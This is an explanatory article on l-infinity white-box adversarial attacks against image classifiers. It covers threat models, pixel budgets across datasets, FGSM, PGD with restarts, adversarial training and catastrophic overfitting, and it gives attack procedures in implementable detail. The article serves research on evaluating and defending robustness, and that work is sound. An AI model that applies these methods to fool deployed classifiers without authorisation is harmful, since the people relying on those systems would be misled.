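# Bounded l-infinity white-box attacks on image classifiers and the comparison of robustness across datasets

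## The threat model, the pixel budget and the datasets

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an image deliberately altered so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person would still see the same thing in it. Research on such images in neural networks dates from 2013. The attacker alters the image after training has finished. Tampering with the training data is a different kind of attack, called poisoning.

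Researchers usually measure a classifier's robustness to adversarial examples by limiting how far an attacker may change each pixel, attacking every image in a test set within that limit, and calculating the percentage of images that the classifier still labels correctly. This percentage depends on the limit, the quality of the attack and the images, so results from different datasets are hard to compare.

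A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted actions. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat it as part of any defence, because a robustness claim without one is either impossible to test or trivial to refute.

### The image and the permitted changes

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. An attacker may change each value separately. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (full brightness), and experimenters usually divide them by 255. An image with $d$ values is then a vector $x$ in $[0,1]^d$, a point in a $d$-dimensional cube.

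A perturbation $\delta$ is a second vector of the same length, which the attacker adds to the image. Its l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The l-infinity norm of a perturbation does not depend on how many pixels the attacker changes. It is 0.1 whether the attacker raises only one value by 0.1 or shifts all 3,072 values by 0.1, some up and some down.

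The budget, written epsilon or $\varepsilon$, is the ceiling on this norm. Together with the rule that pixel values must stay valid, it fixes the set of images that the attacker may submit in place of $x$:

$$S_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' \in [0,1]^d : |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{for every } i\}$$

Geometrically, this is a box centred at $x$ and clipped to the cube. With a budget of 0.3, a mid-grey value of 0.5 can move anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, but a black value can only rise to 0.3 and a white one can only fall to 0.7. A purely black-and-white image therefore gives the attacker half the range in every coordinate that a mid-grey image does.

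Many papers state budgets in steps of an 8-bit pixel value. A budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight steps in either direction, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model itself. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) lists the architecture, parameters, gradients and training data as what a white-box attacker typically knows. The attack relies mainly on the gradients. A classifier's loss grows as the model assigns a lower probability to the correct label, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each of the $d$ values, the direction and rate at which a small change would raise the loss. Anyone who has the weights can compute the whole gradient in a single backward pass through the network. A black-box attacker has only the model's predictions or predicted probabilities.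 *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) still makes this distinction, with the same l-infinity limit, for classifiers of cybersecurity data.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights, which real attackers seldom have. Carlini and colleagues justify this assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that designers should assume the enemy knows how the system works. A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but the reverse does not hold. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), which looks back at the robustness literature, adds that white-box access permits the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement, and that such access was easy because researchers routinely published their models.

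Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small secret, like the key to a cipher, if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the model. Random numbers drawn anew for each prediction meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can find it by subtraction. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* describes a network with twice as many outputs as classes and withholds from the attacker the final step, which maps the extra outputs back to real classes. It acknowledges that repeated queries could recover this mapping, so the secret fails the second condition, and a robustness figure that relies on it is hard to compare with an ordinary white-box figure.

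An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label chosen beforehand. The untargeted task is easier in principle, but an attacker who tries every wrong label as a target sometimes does better. This is because untargeted methods typically lower the model's confidence in the correct label, while targeted methods raise its confidence in another, and the two searches can end at different perturbed images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports a small example on handwritten digits, where one network kept 93.2% accuracy against a 40-step untargeted attack and 92.7% against a targeted attack of the same length.

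### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. For $n$ test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and a model $f$ that returns a label,

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,f(x') = y_i \ \text{for every } x' \in S_\varepsilon(x_i)\,\big]$$

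where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The unmodified image always lies in its own box, so an image that the model already gets wrong counts as a failure, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. At a budget of zero the two coincide. As the budget grows each box contains the smaller ones, and robust accuracy can only fall or stay level.

Some papers report the attack's success rate instead, and Carlini and colleagues note that authors differ on whether an attack counts only if the original image was classified correctly. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on small colour photographs, and it had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under their strongest attack. The attack's success rate was 54% across all test images, but about 48% across those the network had classified correctly before the attack.

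Robustness is hard to establish because the claim covers every image in the box. A single misclassified image disproves it, and anyone can check that image by running the model once. A search that finds no such image doesn't prove the claim, because the box is far too large to search completely. With 8-bit pixels and a budget of 8/255, each value has up to 17 settings, and 3,072 values allow a number of images that is 3,780 digits long. Random sampling helps little. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials; a tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail. Exact calculation is infeasible for networks of useful size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no known method avoids an explosion in running time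 as the network grows.

Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. It counts an image as safe when one particular search failed, and a better search would find adversarial examples for some of those images. Mądry and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits adversarially, on images that they attacked afresh throughout training. At a budget of 0.3, the same network kept 95.6% accuracy against a single-step attack, 91.8% against 100 small steps, and 89.3% when the attack could restart from 20 random points in the box. These results showed that its robust accuracy was at most 89.3%, and a later attack could only lower that bound.

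Results from several attacks should therefore be combined image by image. If one attack fools the classifier on ten images out of a hundred and another fools it on ten different ones, the upper bound on robust accuracy is 80%, although each attack alone gives 90%. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting results this way in such cases.

Certified accuracy approaches the true value from below. It is the share of test images for which someone has proved, usually with a method that tracks how far the network's outputs can move over the whole box, that no permitted perturbation succeeds. Such proofs tend to be loose, and Croce and colleagues warn that they often understate robustness by a wide margin, above all when the training did not prepare the network for certification. A proof also covers only the images it was run on. For a given test set and budget the quantities line up as

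$$\text{certified} \le \text{robust} \le \text{under attack} \le \text{clean}$$

and only the second of them is unknown.

Simple arithmetic can sometimes show that an upper bound on robust accuracy is useless. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey rectangle, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, but that paper used only a one-step attack, and the accuracy must be due to the attack's weakness.

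### Five datasets and their usual budgets

MNIST, published in 1998, contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 10,000 of them in the test set. Most of its pixels are close to pure black or pure white. Classifiers passed 99.7% clean accuracy on it years ago, and researchers still use it mainly because it is small and quick to work with. The usual budget is 0.3, the value Mądry and colleagues used.

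Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, built a replacement for MNIST with the same image size, number of classes and split into training and test images, so a researcher need only change the address the data is loaded from. The pictures are product photographs from the online shop Zalando, showing items such as shirts, trousers, bags and boots. They inverted the brightness, which puts the garments on a nearly black background, and left out white products because they had too little contrast. The garments vary far more in shade and texture than pen strokes do. The task is harder even without an attacker. Of the simple classifiers they tried, the one that did best on the clothes reached 89.7% accuracy there and 97.3% on the digits. They set no budget for attacks, and later experimenters have not agreed on one.

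SVHN (Street View House Numbers) also contains digits, but they are cropped from colour photographs of buildings. Netzer, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, collected more than 600,000 of them: 73,257 for training, 26,032 for testing, and the rest as an additional, somewhat easier training set. Blur, shadow and odd typefaces are common, and pixel values spread over the whole range. Netzer and colleagues contrast these images with the "quasi-binary" characters of MNIST and estimate human accuracy at 98.0%. Attacks on SVHN usually have a budget of 8/255, as in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024).

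CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of the same small size, sorted into ten classes of animals and vehicles. Its pixel values are also spread fairly continuously between black and white. The budget is again 8/255, and *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* calls an untargeted white-box attack at that budget the most commonly adopted test. ImageNet is much larger in every respect. It has 1,000 classes, and different models use its photographs at different resolutions. Croce and colleagues use a budget of 4/255 for ImageNet on their public leaderboard.

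| Dataset | Image | Values per image | Classes | Usual budget | Longest permitted change (Euclidean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 10 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 10 | none settled | depends on budget |
| SVHN | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, read at 224 × 224 | colour | 150,528 | 1,000 | 4/255 | 6.1 |

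The budgets differ across datasets because some images stay recognisable under more noise than others. Croce and colleagues use values from earlier work that were intended to keep the correct label the same for every perturbation within the budget, though this does not hold for every image. According to Carlini and colleagues, people can often still read an MNIST digit under noise of 0.3, but noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognisable, so the MNIST budget would not be a sensible test on CIFAR-10.

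The last column of the table comes from a short calculation. Euclidean length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker spends the full budget on every value, each of the $d$ squared changes equals $\varepsilon^2$, and the length is

$$\sqrt{d\,\varepsilon^2} = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}$$

For MNIST this gives 0.3 × √784 = 0.3 × 28 = 8.4. For SVHN and CIFAR-10 it gives 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 0.0314 × 55.4 ≈ 1.74. The attacker can always reach this length if the budget is at most 0.5, because every value then has room to move by the full budget in at least one direction.

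The MNIST budget is nearly ten times that of CIFAR-10 per pixel, but not quite five times as large when measured by the Euclidean length of the whole change to the image. ImageNet's budget is half of CIFAR-10's per pixel, yet it permits a change more than three times as long. "A larger budget" therefore has no single meaning across datasets, and neither figure is a measure of how hard the attack is to resist. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) start from this puzzle in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*. The best clean accuracies on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were within three percentage points of each other, but Mądry and colleagues' networks kept 89.3% on MNIST at 0.3 and only 45.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, even though the MNIST budget is far larger.

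### Why this norm

The l-infinity norm is appealing partly because it is convenient. It limits each pixel value separately, so an attacker who exceeds the limit can correct this by clipping each value. A small budget also keeps the altered image looking similar to the original, which is the reason *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) gives for bounding the norm. Ding and colleagues add two practical reasons: l-infinity attacks were the most studied attacks on images, and adversarial training worked comparatively well against them. However, the budget excludes many other changes to an image. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees is hardly noticeable but can change the values along every sharp edge by much more than 8/255. A sticker changes a few pixels enormously, and blur can also exceed the limit wherever the image has fine detail. Carlini and colleagues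 call the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited" and advise separate tests with rotations, shifts and common image corruptions for any defence that claims general robustness. They still defend the model as a controlled test. Real attackers have no reason to keep to a pixel budget, so robustness within it does not guarantee robustness against them, but a classifier that fails within the budget will almost certainly fail against real attackers too.

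## The fast gradient sign method, an attack in one step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest white-box attack within the l-infinity box, needing one gradient and one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Earlier work had found adversarial examples with a general-purpose optimiser, which was too slow to use during training because it solved a new constrained problem for every image. FGSM came out of an attempt to explain why adversarial examples exist. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are too linear, contrary to the usual guess at the time that they are too nonlinear.

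### Many small changes to a linear score

Consider a classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by

$$w \cdot \delta = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i \delta_i$$

Each term involves only one pixel, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. Within the budget, the best choice is to raise a pixel by $\varepsilon$ if its weight is positive and lower it by $\varepsilon$ if its weight is negative. Either way the term becomes $\varepsilon |w_i|$, and the whole perturbation and its effect are

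$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(w), \qquad w \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|$$

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if the weights average 0.01 in size and the budget is 0.1, the score shifts by 784 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.784, although the average pixel contributes 0.001. With the same budget and average weight, a colour image of 3,072 values gives a shift of 3.07, because the shift grows with the number of values while the l-infinity norm of the perturbation stays at 0.1.

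Random noise of the same size shifts the output much less. If each pixel goes up or down at random, most of the contributions cancel. With every weight exactly 0.01 in size, the typical shift is 0.1 × 0.01 × √784 = 0.028, or one twenty-eighth of the shift the attacker achieves. Training on noisy images is therefore a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST images with the full budget added or subtracted at random in each pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of images attacked with FGSM, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

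Clipping the result to the valid pixel range removes some of the shift. For a linear classifier with two classes, the clipped step is still the best possible attack, because every pixel ends at the most harmful value it can reach. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on unmodified digits to 99% after one step with a budget of 0.25.

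### From a linear score to a network

A network's loss $J(x,y)$ is not a linear function of the image, but close to $x$ a linear function approximates it:

$$J(x+\delta,\, y) \approx J(x,y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x J(x,y)$$

The second term has the same form as the linear score, with the gradient in place of the weights. The same argument therefore gives the attack:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

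The attacker runs the network forward once and backward once, moves every pixel by the full budget, and clips the result to the valid pixel range. Unless some pixel's gradient is exactly zero, this gives a corner of the box of allowed images, and FGSM tests no other point.

The method works well only if the approximation holds across the whole box. Goodfellow and colleagues expected it to, because designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. They tested several models on MNIST with a budget of 0.25. The maxout networks in the table below have units that output the largest of several linear functions. The units of an RBF network respond only to images close to a stored pattern.

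| Model | Error under FGSM at 0.25 | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier (linear) | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | 91.1% | not reported |
| RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Maxout network trained on FGSM images | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The budget here is slightly smaller than the later standard of 0.3. Goodfellow and colleagues also report an error rate of 87.15% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.1. They had preprocessed those images to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this 0.1 is not on the scale from 0 to 1 and is not comparable with 8/255.

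The linear explanation predicts that RBF networks, which are far from linear, should be harder to fool into confident mistakes, and they were. It also explains why one adversarial image often fools several models, since models trained on the same task end up with similar weights. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier both misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout and RBF networks. Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that their hypothesis did not explain all of these shared errors.

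Later measurements on larger networks fit the linear explanation less well. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) compared the perturbations from a one-step and a multi-step attack on Inception v3, an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The one-step attack was a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class the network considers least likely. If the network were linear, the two perturbations should point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the average was 0.13. That is well above what two random directions would give in so many dimensions, so the gradient carries useful information, but a single step misses most of what a longer search finds.

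### Why one step measures robustness badly

On ImageNet, the error rate under FGSM hardly changes as the budget grows. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives error rates of about 63 to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 intensity levels of an 8-bit pixel. Larger budgets probably add little because one long step in a straight line overshoots the places where the loss is high.

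FGSM measures robustness less reliably once a network has trained on FGSM images. In the last row of the table above, this training lowered the error rate under white-box attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked the trained network with images they had computed on the untrained one, and its error rate was 19.6%. A white-box attacker should do at least as well as that, so the 17.9% figure overstated the network's robustness.

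Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to ImageNet and found that their networks classified attacked images more accurately than unmodified ones, which is impossible for true robust accuracy. They called the effect label leaking. FGSM computes its gradient from the true label, so the pattern of raised and lowered pixels depends on that label, and a network that trains on many such patterns can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation. One possible remedy is to build the attack without the true label, as the variant aimed at the least likely class does, but *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even in such attacks and argues that it can always happen after training on one-step examples.

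Tramèr and colleagues gave a more general account. Training on one-step examples rewards a low loss on those examples. A network can achieve this by becoming robust, so that no point in the box has a high loss. It can also achieve it if its loss surface becomes sharply curved near each image, so that the gradient there points in a harmless direction and the attack fails, even though other points in the box still have a high loss. The training objective does not favour the first solution over the second.

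Tramèr and colleagues found signs of the second in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained adversarially. The cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations had fallen from 0.13 to 0.02. The average length of the gradients had risen from 0.10 to 0.17, so they had not vanished. With a budget of 16/256, a one-step attack using the network's own gradients caused an error rate of 26.6%, while perturbations copied from a different, undefended network caused 36.3%. On the ordinary Inception v3, the network's own gradients caused more errors than copied perturbations, as expected (69.6% against 43.8%). Tramèr and colleagues also found that taking a small random step before computing the gradient made the one-step attack much stronger, because it moved the starting point out of the curved region.

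### Catastrophic overfitting

Researchers kept training on one-step attacks despite this because the alternative, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes much longer. PGD repeats the gradient-sign step many times with a smaller step size, and each repetition requires a new gradient. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) reports that one pass through the CIFAR-10 training set took 11.0 seconds with FGSM and 59.1 seconds with ten-step PGD.

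In 2020 Wong, Rice and Kolter showed that FGSM training could work if each attack started from a random point in the box. They also described its characteristic failure, catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against multi-step attacks suddenly falls to almost zero partway through training, while accuracy against FGSM stays high or even rises.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse on CIFAR-10, using 8/255 for both training and testing. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the data. Between two consecutive saves of the network, 100 batches apart, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack and a PGD attack dropped from 0.82 to zero, so the training perturbations had become useless. A short iterated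 attack can miss the failure too. A network that ten-step PGD defeated still had 86% accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255, which can move only 6/255 from its starting point.

The collapse has no settled explanation. Pan moved the weights gradually from a robust average of earlier weights to the collapsed ones and found that the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while 69 to 77% of the robustness disappeared. Training therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back towards the robust ones. Lin found training images for which the FGSM step lowers the loss it is supposed to raise, and their number grew nineteenfold as the collapse began. Leaving them out of training only delayed the collapse, which suggests that they are partly a symptom. Lin also traced much of the damage to large weights in the network's early layers, but removing a tenth of these brought accuracy under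 PGD back to only 2.65%. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) proposes that the network overfits to the perturbation as if it were a trigger planted in the training data. These accounts can all be partly right, since each describes a network that neutralises one particular attack.

### The same recipe at 8/255 and 12/255

The following results are from a chapter of Lin's December 2025 thesis that first appeared in 2023. Lin trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four stronger attacks. N-FGSM is a version of FGSM training that starts from larger random noise.

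| Training method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 43.17% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 44.43% | 30.32% | 19.06% | 6.78% |
| PGD, 10 steps (20 at 32/255) | 46.95% | 33.30% | 22.29% | 11.48% |

Each column belongs to separately trained networks, and the training budget evidently matched the test budget. Clean accuracy does not depend on the test budget, so a single network would have the same clean accuracy in every column, but with random-start FGSM it was 83.91% at 8/255 and 66.46% at 12/255. The first row therefore shows that the training recipe fails somewhere between the two budgets, but not how quickly one network's accuracy falls as the attacker's budget grows.

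The match is only nominal for N-FGSM. Lin drew starting noise of up to twice the budget in either direction, then took a step of the full budget. According to *SORA* (2026), the method also leaves out the clipping that would bring the image back into the box. Without it, a pixel can change by up to three times the stated budget during training, or 24/255 in the first column. Part of the method's advantage may come from this wider range, although its clean accuracy at 8/255 was only about three percentage points lower than with the ordinary random start.

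The 43.17% also depends on the training setup. With a larger network, Lin obtained 0.00% accuracy under PGD after random-start FGSM training at 8/255, and 49.72% after N-FGSM training. At 32/255, N-FGSM also ended at 0.00% in another chapter of the thesis, although the table lists 6.78%. The starting weights also matter. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found that on Caltech256, a collection of photographs, FGSM training from scratch collapsed at a budget of 8, whereas fine-tuning a pre-trained network remained stable up to 12.

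The choice of saved network can matter more than any of these. Lin tested networks at the end of training, and plain FGSM training without a random start scored 0.00% at 8/255. The *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), whose results Pan reprints, selects the saved network with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images. Its plain FGSM training scored 37.28% under AutoAttack on the same dataset and budget. The two experiments also differed in network and training length, but selecting a network from before the collapse is probably the main reason for the gap.

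Training on one-step attacks can produce about the same robustness as multi-step training if it is monitored with a stronger attack. Pan checks accuracy under ten-step PGD after every pass through the data and resets the weights to a running average when that accuracy drops by more than eight percentage points. On CIFAR-10, this method reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.49% for PGD training with averaged weights, and none of its four runs collapsed. Pan notes that four successful runs are statistically compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. In one run without the reset, accuracy under PGD stayed high on the held-out images although robustness on the test set had collapsed.

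## Projected gradient descent and the 2017 MNIST and CIFAR-10 models

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats FGSM in small steps, as Kurakin and colleagues had done in 2016. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues added random starting points, trained networks on the resulting adversarial examples, and released two of those networks for other researchers to attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend beginning any l-infinity evaluation with PGD from random starting points.

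### The attack on a single pixel

The settings of the attack on one image $x$ with label $y$ are the budget, a step size $\alpha$, and a number of steps $k$.

1. Start from a random point in the box, by adding a random number between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to each pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.
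4. Clip every value so that it lies within $\varepsilon$ of the original value and between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until $k$ steps are complete.

Steps 2 to 4 make up the PGD update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S_\varepsilon(x)}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

The symbol $\Pi$ stands for projection onto the permitted set, which for a box is the clipping in step 4. The attack raises the loss, but it is called "descent" because optimisers conventionally minimise, and raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

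Suppose a colour value is 100 on the 8-bit scale, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. The value can then range from 92 to 108. The random start puts it at 105, and the next three gradients have the signs in this table.

| Step | Value before | Sign of gradient | After the move | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | + | 107 | 107 |
| 2 | 107 | + | 109 | 108 |
| 3 | 108 | − | 106 | 106 |

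The sign can change at the third step even though this value has hardly moved, because the gradient depends on the whole image and the other 3,071 values have also moved. FGSM cannot make this correction. The pixel range limits how far values near black or white can move. A value that starts at 3 can only move between 0 and 11. If it is at 1 and the gradient is negative, the step takes it to −1 and clipping returns it to 0.

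An attacker can repeat the procedure from other random starting points. These runs are called restarts, and the attack succeeds on an image if any of them produces a wrong label.

### Step size, number of steps and restarts

A quick check exposes many weak attacks. After a random start, a pixel may be at one edge of its range when the most harmful value is at the other edge, a distance of $2\varepsilon$ away. The attack can cross the box only if

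$$k\,\alpha \ge 2\varepsilon$$

An attack that starts from the original image needs only $k\alpha \ge \varepsilon$ to reach an edge. The three-step attack that Pan's collapsed network withstood does not meet even this weaker condition.

The attacks that Mądry and colleagues used for training could not always cross the full range of allowed perturbations. On MNIST, they took 40 steps of 0.01, a total of 0.4 against a full width of 0.6, though this is enough for a black pixel, whose range is only half as wide. On CIFAR-10, they took 7 steps of 2/255, a total of 14/255 against a width of 16/255. The strongest CIFAR-10 test attack took 20 steps of the same size, a total of 40/255, which is more than enough to cross the range.

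An attack should take at least enough steps to reach the edge of the budget, but it may need more because pixels change direction along the way. Carlini and colleagues say the number of steps needed generally grows with the budget and shrinks as the step size grows. With a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 1/255, eight steps would reach the edge, but they expect attacks to converge within 100 or 1,000. They advise doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often. By this test, the shorter attacks on the 2017 networks had not converged. Going from 40 to 100 steps lowered accuracy on MNIST from 93.2% to 91.8%, and going from 7 to 20 lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 50.0% to 45.8%.

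On MNIST, restarts reduced accuracy more than extra steps did. Twenty runs of 40 steps reduced accuracy to 90.4%, compared with 91.8% for a single run of 100 steps, but required eight times as many gradient computations. Carlini and colleagues report that using at least 10 random starts has been effective in earlier work.

The best step size is harder to find. Long steps cross the box quickly but overshoot, while short steps settle near the starting point and can miss a better maximum further away. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran a variant of PGD for 1,000 steps with each of seven fixed step sizes, from one hundredth of the budget to twice the budget. The loss tended to level off too low at every step size, so running many steps does not guarantee a strong attack. The best step size also differed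 between networks. Their Auto-PGD attack adjusts the step size as it runs.

### The choice of loss

PGD can climb any loss that rises as the classification gets worse. A network computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities $p_i$. The two usual losses are cross-entropy, which is also the usual loss for training, and the margin between the best wrong class and the correct one:

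$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \mathrm{margin} = \max_{i\ne y} z_i - z_y$$

The margin is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the image. Researchers usually call it the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner, who used it in their attacks.

On the 2017 networks the choice hardly matters. With 40 steps on MNIST, cross-entropy left 93.2% accuracy and the margin loss 94.0%. On other networks cross-entropy can fail completely, for a reason visible in its gradient:

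$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If the network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, every coefficient in this formula is close to 0, and the computer may round the gradient to exactly 0. The sign of 0 is 0, so the attack stops changing the pixels. A designer can cause this by multiplying all the logits by a large constant, without changing the network's predictions.

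Croce and Hein found the problem in a CIFAR-10 network that another group had published as a defence. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced the network's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, but a targeted attack with a rescaled margin loss reduced it to 41.16%. Dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD with cross-entropy much more effective. Across 43 networks, accuracy under the best fixed-step version of PGD averaged 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss. The choice of loss can therefore make one network look several percentage points more robust than another.

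### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues described attack and defence with one formula. If $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, adversarial training should solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S_\varepsilon(x)} J_\theta(x',y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches the box for the point with the highest loss. The outer minimisation is the training, which searches for weights that keep this highest loss low on average. FGSM training fits the same formula but uses a linear approximation in place of the inner maximum. If the inner maximum were close to zero for every image, no permitted perturbation could fool the network. Training on PGD images gives no such guarantee, because PGD may miss the maximum.

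Each training update runs PGD on a batch of images using the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. A single random start per image is enough, since the next pass through the data uses a new one. With seven attack steps, an update needs about eight forward and backward passes instead of one.

Lowering the loss at one attacked point may not lower the maximum over the box, because the maximum may move when the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies the procedure for smooth losses. It implies that the weight gradient at a true maximiser gives a direction that lowers the maximum. Real networks break the theorem's assumptions because their losses have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maximisers. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment instead, and found that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

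Very small networks trained on PGD images ended up predicting the same class for every image, although ordinary training had given the same networks good accuracy. PGD training needs a larger network because separating the l-infinity boxes around images takes a more complicated decision boundary than separating the images themselves. On CIFAR-10, making the network's layers ten times wider raised clean accuracy after PGD training from 79.4% to 87.3%, but raised accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

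### A hundred thousand restarts

Networks trained on FGSM images were often robust only to FGSM. Mądry and colleagues argued that training on PGD images should protect against more than PGD, because PGD came close to the best that any first-order attack (one that uses only gradients of the loss) could do.

Mądry and colleagues' main evidence was the distribution of the losses that PGD reached. They took five test images from each dataset and ran PGD from 100,000 random points in each image's box until the loss levelled off. The final losses for each image were tightly clustered, with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. However, the end points were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the directions to them from the original image were close to perpendicular. The loss surface therefore has many separate peaks of nearly the same height, and an attacker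 who reaches one gains little by looking for another. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other first-order attack would find much higher peaks. They compared robustness against first-order attacks to security in cryptography, where a system counts as secure if attackers with limited computing power cannot break it.

They also admitted that there might be isolated points of higher loss that a gradient-based search would not find. Another weakness is that the experiment measured loss, whereas robust accuracy depends on predicted labels. Two maxima with nearly equal loss can lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary, so only one of them causes a misclassification. This evidently happened on MNIST, where running 100-step PGD from twenty starting points instead of one lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. For about 250 of the 10,000 test images, the attack's success depended on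 the starting point.

### The two results and their settings

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | two convolutional layers and one layer of 1,024 units | wide residual network |
| Budget | 0.3 | 8/255 |
| Training attack | 40 steps of 0.01 | 7 steps of 2/255 |
| Strongest test attack | 100 steps, 20 starts | 20 steps of 2/255 |
| Clean accuracy | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy under that attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |

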